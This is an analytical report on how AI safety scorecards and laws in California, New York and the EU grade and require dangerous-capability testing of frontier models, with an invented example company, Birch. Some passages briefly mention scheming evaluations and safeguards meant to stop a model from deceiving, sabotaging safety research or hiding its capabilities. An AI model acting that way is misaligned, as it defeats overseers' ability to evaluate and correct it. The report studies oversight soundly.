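The sheet has entries for dangerous capability evaluations on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals of its own) and manipulation. For each, the researchers note the company's tests, conclusions and reasoning. They also check whether the company released the same version of the model that it tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of tests but described the changes.

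These entries give reviewers a good idea of how many tests a company ran, but a weaker idea of how good the tests were. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.5 has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. The researchers recorded that the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, but not what GPT-5.5 scored. A reviewer would have to open the system card to judge the result, or to judge whether the questions resembled the work of making a weapon. Some reviewers may not have done so every time, because they had nine companies and five kinds of risk to get through.

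The reviewers' grades are hard to follow even on coverage. Two reviewers praised OpenAI for the broadest coverage of risks, yet the sheet lists no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported some. The institute mentions the same omission as a gap in Meta's testing. The two reviewers may have meant the variety of OpenAI's tests within each kind of risk.

The institute says the indicator covers "how clearly a company explains its elicitation strategy". Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of a set of hacking exercises and reported how often it succeeded in a single attempt. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 sixteen times on its own exercises and reported success within twelve attempts. Allowing more attempts raises a score, so a reader who didn't know the two methods could easily misjudge how the models compare.

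A clear explanation is therefore worth rewarding, but it is separate from good elicitation. If Alder, the invented company from the first section, explained its poor elicitation in detail, it would do well by the indicator's definition. But a careful reviewer would notice the weak method and could mark it down, because the grading scale mentions the quality of elicitation. A company that elicited its model's abilities well but published nothing would get no credit. Google DeepMind nearly had this problem. Its system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned only one technique, a mode that gives the model more time to reason. The institute took the rest from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer card referred readers to it.

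Good writing helps a company less when it is graded on human uplift trials, which compare people's performance with and without the model's help. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with PhDs tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. It ran none for Opus 4.7. Outside researchers included Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro in a laboratory trial with novices. The institute recorded these earlier trials but found none for any of the nine current models.

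Independent review comes closest of the six to assurance. The institute looks for outside experts who check that a company's internal evaluations are accurate and properly run, and who judge their quality and the company's reading of the results. These tasks cover most of the four claims a company makes when it publishes results and releases a model. The sheet's entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

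In external testing, outsiders run their own tests and don't necessarily check the company's. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all allowed some external testing before release, though the institute questions how independent many of the testers were.

The companies' bug bounties vary in how relevant they are to severe risks. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that reliably gets past its model's safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on its biology questions. xAI's programme excludes the model's behaviour and covers ordinary software flaws. According to the sheet, Meta's bounties cover only privacy and security problems, but elsewhere in the Index the institute praises Meta because its bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors". Both statements can be right only if Meta's rules changed or the institute defined catastrophic risk very broadly.

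Meta's D+ is the most puzzling of the nine grades. On the institute's scale, a D means fragmented assessments and no external review, but Meta described several elicitation techniques and named eight outside organisations that had helped with testing or biosecurity work. It also reported that its Muse Spark model reached the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Anthropic got a C+ even though the sheet lists only one outside tester for Opus 4.7, the UK's AI Security Institute, and a reviewer complained of its "minimal external footprint". The panel may have had good reasons, such as doubts about Meta's safeguards or the quality of its tests. Readers can't tell whether it did, because they have only fragments of the reviewers' comments and no individual grades.

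### What better disclosure is worth

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. A company that raises its Information Sharing grade from a D (1.0) to a B (3.0) therefore adds (3.0 − 1.0)/6, or about 0.33, to its overall score, and it can do this without changing its testing.

A company could also improve its grade without disclosing any more about its tests. None of the ten Information Sharing indicators directly covers evaluation results, which count under Risk Assessment. Companies earn credit in this domain for publishing the standing instructions they give their models, describing how the models should behave, signing voluntary agreements and supporting safety laws. They also earn it for answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company that disagreed with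 the ban would lose credit for its opinion, however well it tested its models.

xAI has a D in Information Sharing. If its underlying score there is exactly 1.0, a B would lift it from 0.65 to 0.98 overall, and from an F to a D-. The same improvement would take Alibaba Cloud from 0.87 to 1.20, or from a D- to a D.

If Anthropic stopped testing its models for severe risks and its Risk Assessment score fell from 2.3 to zero, its overall score would drop by 0.38 points to 2.28, level with OpenAI and still ahead of Google DeepMind. The reviewers would surely lower its scores in other domains too, and the public reaction would be severe. But the averaging alone would not stop a company with no credible testing from ranking near the top.

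The Index sets out to measure safety practice as a whole, so it's reasonable for its overall grade to count more than testing. Reporting serious incidents to governments, for instance, is valuable whatever a company's tests look like. But someone who wants to know about testing is better off reading the Risk Assessment sheet than relying on the overall grade.

### A scorecard by one researcher

AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, was a weighted scorecard of what companies do to prevent catastrophic risks. Fixed weights, which SaferAI's ratings also use, let readers see how much each action counts, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give it. A single grader can apply the same standard to every company more easily than a panel can, but anything the grader tends to overlook will affect all the scores.

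Relying on one person also risks the information going out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, before any of the nine models on the institute's Risk Assessment sheets came out. He has not updated his companion site on companies' safety claims since the start of that month. The institute still uses his record of companies' safety research for its Existential Safety domain, and adds newer papers and companies that he did not cover.

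### Grading claims that nobody has verified

The main weakness of the Future of Life Institute's method is that the institute cannot independently verify what companies claim. It "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. The institute also has difficulty distinguishing a company that does poor work from one that does good work but says little about it.

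If a company left an alarming result out of its system card, as Alder did in the first example, a reviewer could not tell from the grading sheet that it was missing. A news report or a whistleblower might happen to reveal the omission. A Risk Assessment grade is therefore a reviewer's opinion of the tests a company chose to describe.

Secrecy also affects the choice of indicators. The institute does not grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. This is a sensible response to missing evidence, but many readers will take the grade as complete even though it omits an important safeguard.

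Part of the Index does draw on outside measurements. For Current Harms, the institute uses benchmarks such as HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford researchers that cover things like refusing violent requests and avoiding social bias. Out of a maximum of 1, Alibaba's model scored 0.98, OpenAI's 0.97, Anthropic's 0.96 and Mistral's 0.67. Google's model got zero on the bias test, probably because of a technical fault, and its published average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests. With the zero included, it would be 0.70. Most of these tests measure whether a model behaves well when asked for something harmful, not what it could do for someone who got past its refusals.

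The Future of Life Institute defends grading by arguing that competition may reward profit over safety. In its summary of the Index, it says that making safety practices visible and comparable puts reputational pressure on companies and pushes them towards higher standards. It also wants to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty promises.

Grades can plausibly put pressure on companies through their reputations, even if the grades are imprecise. But companies will feel that pressure mainly over things reviewers can see. A company might raise its grade as much by signing another voluntary agreement as by explaining its elicitation methods, though the explanation would give outsiders much more to examine.

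Mistral, which came last, complained to Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, the files needed to run and modify a model. It said its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

Mistral has a point on at least one indicator. The institute checks whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is easy when they have the weights. Outsiders can also test an open model without the company's permission, though usually only after release, when the company can no longer withdraw it. But Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model, and it came fifth, ahead of xAI, which keeps its best model closed. The institute also found nothing to report for Mistral on any of the six Risk Assessment indicators, even though a company that publishes its weights can publish its test results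 too.

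## How much a grade can be relied on

A grade is reliable if another competent grader, given the same evidence, would give about the same grade. It is valid if it measures what readers think it measures. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Two people who graded safety frameworks by page count would give the same grades, but a longer framework isn't necessarily better.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told its business readers that the index's scores are more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products, and that they are not a certification of how safely a particular model performs. Many readers will take a safety grade to mean that a company's models are safe, which is more than the graders claim.

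### Meta and Google DeepMind

The scorecards disagree about which of these two companies does better.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Text of the safety framework | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions to prevent catastrophic risks | 5% | 20% |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Overall safety practice | D (1.10) | C (2.08) |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Overall safety practice | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) |

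Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework makes more explicit commitments. Meta promises to map how a model could cause each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and describes concrete scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. It scored 41% on this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies. Its promises to monitor models after release are also more detailed. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

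Stein-Perlman (2025) graded companies for AI Lab Watch using public information on what they had done. He gave Google DeepMind 26% on planning for dangerous capabilities that might appear soon and 13% on sharing information about risks. Meta got zero on both. The AI Safety Index also counts things that a framework's text doesn't show, including published safety research.

Stelling and colleagues therefore see the assessments as complementary. That reasonably explains the overall scores, since a company can write a decent framework and do little else. It doesn't explain the Index's grades for Safety Frameworks, one of its six domains, where the reviewers use SaferAI's criteria. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ in that domain and Meta a D+. By Summer 2026 the gap had narrowed to a C and a C-, with Google DeepMind still ahead. Graders using much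 the same criteria had ranked the two companies in opposite orders.

This is an imperfect test of reliability because the institute's reviewers choose their own weights, and what they know about a company's other conduct may affect how they read its framework. Companies also revise their frameworks between assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists SaferAI's scores for identifying risks as 33% for Meta and 17% for Google DeepMind. In the later paper, Meta scores 23% and Google DeepMind 22%. New wording in the frameworks may account for some or all of that change, but the totals alone don't show how much.

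### What the weights do

SaferAI weights its four categories equally, and counting risk reduction twice is enough to reverse the order of the two companies.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Equal weights | Reducing risks counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.5 | 21.8 |

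With risk reduction given double weight, Meta's score is (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15)/5 = 21.0, and Google DeepMind's is (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12)/5 = 21.8. A smaller change would also put Google DeepMind ahead, since the two companies tie when risk reduction makes up about 32% of the total instead of 25%. Someone could reasonably give risk reduction more weight, on the grounds that identifying and analysing risks is only useful if the company then reduces them.

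First place is almost as fragile. Anthropic leads OpenAI 34% to 33% because of its governance score, and OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the overall score.

Other rankings depend much less on how the categories are weighted. Anthropic beat Cohere in all four categories, so no choice of weights could put Cohere ahead. In 33 of the 66 pairs among the twelve companies, one company scored at least as high as the other in every category. Some of the remaining pairs would switch places only if the weights changed drastically. For example, Meta would overtake Anthropic only if risk analysis made up more than three quarters of the total.

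In the Summer 2026 Index, Google DeepMind gets a higher letter grade than Meta in all six domains. Reweighting the domains could not put Meta ahead, so the disagreement with SaferAI must come from the evidence each group considers and how its graders judge it.

### How far graders disagree

Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might disagree about, for example, whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They reviewed one another's scores and "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This probably made the scores more consistent, but it also means readers can't tell from the final scores how often independent graders would have agreed.

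A better check is for two people to grade separately and compare results before they discuss anything. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, a proposal for standard reporting of AI tests, did this when two reviewers sorted 730 recommendations into categories. They reported Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Where each item could have only one label, Reuel and colleagues got kappas between 0.865 and 0.895. These are high, but sorting recommendations may well be easier than judging a safety framework.

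The allowance for chance is useful when most scores are low, as SaferAI's are. Suppose two graders each give a zero on 80% of criteria, at random. They would agree on whether to give a zero 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agreed 84% of the time, kappa would be only 0.5.

Stelling and colleagues give no such figure in describing their scoring, so readers have to guess how large the errors are. If a second grader's score on each of the 65 criteria typically differed by 15 points in either direction, much of the difference would average out. With equal weights and independent errors, a company's total would typically shift by 15/√65, or about 1.9 points, and the gap between two companies by about 2.6. A one-point lead would mean very little, while Anthropic's 26-point lead over Cohere would be safe. The real errors in the totals may be larger, because a grader who misreads one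 vague promise is likely to misread similar ones. A grader who was strict with every company would lower all the scores but change the ranking much less.

The Future of Life Institute could publish the range of its reviewers' confidential grades for each domain without naming them. Readers would then know whether a C meant that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

That information would also help readers interpret OpenAI's 2.28 in the Summer 2026 Index, which the institute calls both a C and a C+. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a grade one full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by 1/18, or about 0.06, enough to clearly earn the C+.

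Scores from successive editions offer some indirect evidence. The first column below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
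| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The top three kept their order throughout, which is mildly reassuring. But six of the seven reviewers in Summer 2026 had also served on the previous panel, so the stability may partly reflect reviewers repeating their earlier opinions.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved. The company's practices may have changed, but the grading also changed. For Winter 2025, the institute added two reviewers, changed several indicators and gave the panel an explanation of Chinese regulation so that reviewers wouldn't judge Chinese companies by Western habits of disclosure. For Summer 2026, it added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Two reviewers also left, one joined, and the panel assessed a new DeepSeek model. With so many changes, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise and fall came from DeepSeek.

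### When a company publishes nothing

Even if graders agreed perfectly, their grades might not track safety. The first difficulty is deciding how to treat missing evidence. SaferAI gives zero for anything a framework leaves out, which makes sense for grading promises but would make less sense for grading conduct. One company might test its models thoroughly for biological risks and keep the work secret, perhaps for fear of helping attackers, while another doesn't test at all. A grader who has only public documents couldn't tell the two apart.

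A blank, where a company has published no tests, is evidence of poor testing but not proof. It should become stronger evidence as more careful companies publish. As an invented example, suppose half of all companies test well, and 80% of these publish their tests, compared with 30% of the others. A company that publishes nothing then has about a 22% chance of being a good tester (0.2/(0.2 + 0.7)). If 95% of good testers published and the others' rate stayed the same, the chance would fall to about 7%.

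Collman, Rogero and Brewer take a less charitable view in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews five companies' frameworks for a series of personal essays published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that gaps in the documents reflect real inadequacies in the companies' plans. They think companies have strong reasons not to publish an honest estimate of total risk, because it would put off investors and alarm policymakers. Their argument is plausible for plans and risk estimates, but less persuasive for the details of biological tests, which a careful company might have good reasons to withhold.

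The Future of Life Institute's reviewers treated missing evidence in different ways. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies got an F for Governance, so on balance the lack of evidence seems to have hurt them. An absence of complaints is hard to interpret, because staff may be content or afraid to speak.

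Missing documents also affect which companies get a grade. Stelling and colleagues rank only companies that published a framework. This leaves out six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one and hadn't done so. Cohere, which did publish one, therefore comes last with 8%. The Future of Life Institute also grades companies without a framework. It gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F for Safety Frameworks, but gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

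### Better documents, better grades

A company can also raise its grade by describing what it already does. In the Winter 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Google DeepMind had "improved governance and accountability mechanisms" by sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. Sharing these details was useful but didn't necessarily change the policy. Anthropic received similar praise, partly for promising to release its own policy soon.

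Meta didn't answer the institute's survey for that edition but did for the next one, and its Information Sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade fell from a C to a D. Answering the survey is one of the domain's ten indicators, so part of each change probably reflects only whether the company answered. That can't explain all of Meta's rise, since the institute also found that Meta had run more internal and outside evaluations.

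xAI's framework is a more troubling case. Its score for identifying risks was 5% in July 2025 and 22% in SaferAI's later paper, after the company had replaced a draft framework with a final one. According to Stelling and colleagues, the final version left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft, and xAI's Grok 4 model had already exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. So xAI improved its score in one category while it removed limits that its own model had passed.

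Fuller documents have some value, partly because writing them may force a company to settle questions it has been avoiding. But a higher grade alone doesn't show whether the company changed its practices or only how it describes them.

Whistleblowing is one of the few subjects on which the Index directly compares companies' documents with their conduct. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were "not consistent" with their policies. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it. A grade based only on the policy would have been too high. Journalists watch large American companies closely, so companies that get less attention may have similar problems that nobody has reported.

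### Grades and outcomes

The most direct test of validity would be to see whether companies with better grades cause less harm. Neither Stelling and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute reports such a comparison or cites one when discussing related research. Stelling and colleagues say that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". That assumption is reasonable, but they don't test it.

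It would be hard to test whether companies with better grades cause less harm. Catastrophes are rare, and there are very few companies to compare. With nine companies, the correlation between their rank on the Index and their rank on some measure of harm would need to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The companies with the best grades also tend to have the most capable models, which could cause more harm even if the companies are careful. And the Index already counts incidents under Current Harms, so its overall grade would partly match the incident record because of how the grade is calculated.

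Researchers could start by checking whether outsiders who repeat a highly graded company's tests get similar results, or whether the company keeps promises that have a deadline. Neither check would measure catastrophic risk, but both would show whether a good grade predicts anything besides the quality of the company's documents.

An average may also be the wrong measure. Collman and colleagues give an example from computer security, where a defender who protects 99% of a system may still stop only 1% of attacks, because attackers look for the unprotected part. If catastrophic risk works like this, a company's weakest area could matter far more than its average. Reporting each company's lowest category score next to its total would at least make weaknesses easier to spot.

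### Small differences that look like safety

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused AI companies of "safety-washing" by promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal. Scorecards could make this easier, because a ranking always puts some company first. If one company had a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and every other company had a 10% chance, the one with the 9% chance would deserve first place but would still be far too dangerous.

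Collman and colleagues would probably regard ranking the frameworks as a distraction. None of the frameworks they reviewed stated how much risk would remain after all the safeguards, or included a process for putting probabilities on it. Without such estimates, an outsider can't tell whether the gap between first and last place represents a large or trivial reduction in risk.

The graders' best defence is that they mark against absolute standards and their marks are low. No company has scored above a C+ in the last three editions of the Index, and SaferAI's highest score is 34%, so the results are awkward to advertise. The press has also reported that the marks are low. eWEEK said in its headline that no company had scored above a C+, and when Axios reported that Anthropic had come first, it added that the company "received only a C+ overall".

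Another defence is that graders who publish their reasons let readers check the judgements and change the weights. Stein-Perlman, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted having doubts about his own numbers and saw AI Lab Watch mostly as a collection of information. He thought the numbers were much better than nothing. When a reader asked what a score of 37% meant, nobody gave a definition, but one of the site's designers had already argued that the numbers helped people find the parts worth reading, such as those where companies differed most.

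This is a good answer for SaferAI's ratings, if readers are willing to recalculate the grades themselves. But a reader of the Index who thinks elicitation should count for more than bug bounties can't recalculate the Risk Assessment grade, because the reviewers didn't grade the two separately.

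## Duties to report tests and duties to test adequately

California, New York and the European Union have written parts of the safety framework and the system card into law, so companies can't ignore these requirements as they can a scorecard. Most of the rules cover what a company writes and publishes. Only the European rules clearly require a company's tests to be good enough to find a danger.

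### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers who want companies to test their models for severe risks can choose among at least four kinds of rule. A reporting duty requires a company to disclose which tests it ran and what they found. An own-policy rule requires a company to follow its own safety framework. An adequacy duty requires a company's tests to meet a standard of quality that someone else sets. A release rule forbids a company from releasing a model that is too dangerous.

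Birch, another invented company, shows how much the choice matters. It earns more than $500 million a year and trains very large models, so it falls under all the laws discussed here. Its framework requires staff to ask each new model 20 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and to add extra safeguards if the model answers 15 or more correctly. The latest model answers 11 correctly. Birch truthfully publishes the score and a description of the test, then releases the model without extra safeguards.

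| Rule | What a regulator would have to establish | Does Birch comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Whether Birch disclosed the test and its result truthfully | Yes |
| Own-policy rule | Whether Birch ran the test it promised and acted on the score | Yes |
| Adequacy duty | Whether the test could have revealed a dangerous model | Not under any serious standard |
| Release rule | Whether the model is too dangerous to release | Nobody knows |

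Twenty questions are too few. If the model could correctly answer 80% of all the questions Birch might have asked, it would still have about a one in five chance of getting 14 or fewer right on a random 20, and so avoiding the safeguards. With 200 questions and the same 75% threshold, that chance would fall below 4%. But even a longer test would only measure how well the model picks answers from a list, which is very different from helping someone plan and carry out laboratory work.

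Birch has complied with the release rule if its model is harmless and broken it if the model is dangerous, regardless of its poor test and its honesty. But a regulator would need evidence to tell whether the model is dangerous, and Birch's test provides very little. A release rule therefore works much better alongside an adequacy duty.

### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a duty to report with a duty for developers to follow their own policies. Its main provisions apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability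 thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

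Birch would probably comply with all of this. Its framework has a threshold, its report summarises the test, and it can truthfully write that no outside evaluators took part. SB 53 sets no minimum for the number, difficulty or realism of a company's tests. The legislature wrote in its statement of intent that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not include those words among the duties.

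SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements is the closest the law comes to a check on test quality. Birch doesn't violate the ban if it says only that the model answered 11 of 20 questions correctly. If it adds that its testing has ruled out help with biological weapons, the state could argue that 20 questions can't support that claim. Birch would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable in the circumstances. It could also avoid the dispute by claiming less, because SB 53 doesn't require a company to say that its model is safe enough.

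A Birch scientist alarmed by the test could tell the state's attorney general. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But the attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 only if Birch had broken one of the law's other rules, such as the duty to follow its own framework.

Birch can also change that framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it.

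California's legislature had earlier passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to take reasonable care to prevent one. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 seeks to implement. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

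Under SB 1047, Birch would have had to do more than report honestly. The state could have argued in court that a company taking reasonable care would ask more than 20 questions, and Birch could have objected that nobody had told it how many were enough.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect and concerned the requirement that companies follow their own safety policies. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

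OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, saying it did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

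OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It had written in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that the model had not shown this ability. It based that conclusion on proxy evaluations, which measure autonomy only indirectly, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

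Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

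California's attorney general could have settled the question by bringing a case. When Nolan asked, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The dispute therefore had no official outcome when she reported on it.

The two readings raise different questions for a court. If high cybersecurity risk alone triggers the safeguards, the court needs to decide only whether OpenAI had them in place. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, the court has to decide whether OpenAI's proxy tests were good enough to rule out that autonomy, and SB 53 contains no standard for judging them. A dispute about whether a company kept its promise can therefore depend on the quality of its tests.

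Good faith might not protect OpenAI if the Midas Project's reading is right. SB 53 makes a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but not for failing to follow one's own framework, which is a separate violation. If OpenAI's explanation in the system card changed the framework's meaning rather than clarifying it, SB 53 would also require OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification.

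A rule that holds companies to their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less. SaferAI gives higher scores for "we will" than for "we may consider", but a company that writes "we will" now risks a penalty in California if it doesn't follow through. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

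### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

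The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no ban on releasing dangerous models. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Birch would probably comply in New York too. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, matches SB 53 in requiring summaries of assessments and results, requiring companies to follow their own frameworks, and banning misleading statements. It is slightly stricter about detail, since a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten matters, while California requires it only to describe its approach. New York also requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

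The largest difference is that New York will have a dedicated office, inside its Department of Financial Services, with the power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could perhaps make Birch publish its questions or say how many times it asked each one. The act has no similar provision for setting standards for the tests themselves. But from 2028 the office must report on the law every year and may recommend changes, which could include such standards.

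### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does include a duty to test adequately. Article 55 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission, explains one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies don't have to sign the Code and can show that they comply by other means.

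The European Commission says the Code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires tests with "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning that the results are accurate within the test, are a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and can be reproduced by other researchers. The Code's examples of how a company can show this include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and measures of statistical power (the chance that a test will detect a real effect).

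If Birch signed the Code, it would fall short in several ways:

| What the Code requires | What Birch did |
|---|---|
| Accurate results, shown for instance by adequate samples and repeated runs | Asked 20 questions once |
| Results that are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | Used multiple-choice questions only |
| Elicitation at least as good as that of the people who might misuse the model | Made no special effort |
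| Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | None |
| Assessment of cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, as well as weapons | Tested only biology |
| Independent outside evaluators, with limited exceptions | None |

Under the Code, testers should also have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers should look for refusals or software faults that artificially lower the score. At least 20 business days is an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

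Signatories also accept a release rule, under which they may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company chooses its own criteria, so Birch might be tempted to choose lenient ones. But the company must justify its criteria, make them measurable for the main risks, and leave a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation. Birch would have to explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, why 14 correct answers out of 20 was an acceptable score.

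The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. A company must send it all the relevant test results, an account of how testers elicited and scored them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office can request more. The company only needs to publish a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The office could therefore discover that Birch's test was poor without the public learning much about it.

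The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, according to the Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch). For a company of Birch's size, the maximum fine is at least fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

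The AI Office has begun enforcing the EU AI Act by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some covered copyright, and others covered security, independent evaluation, and the monitoring of models on the market. A company can face a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq.

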